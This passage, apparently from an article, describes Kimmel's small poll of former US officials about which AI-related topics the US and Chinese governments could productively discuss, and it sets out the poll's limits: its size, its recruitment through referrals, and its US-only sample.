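Kimmel explains that the first three are technical enough for experts to discuss and that the two governments' interests generally align on them. A government that refused to discuss terrorists using AI to make weapons would give its rival more reason to suspect indifference than one that refused to discuss limits on its own models.

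The poll is too small to support a precise ranking, since one or two different participants could have changed the order. Kimmel also found the participants through his professional connections and referrals. They rated the chance of progress, not whether a government would attend. The officials in the poll had all worked for the United States. A similar poll of former Chinese officials could show which American refusals would surprise Beijing.
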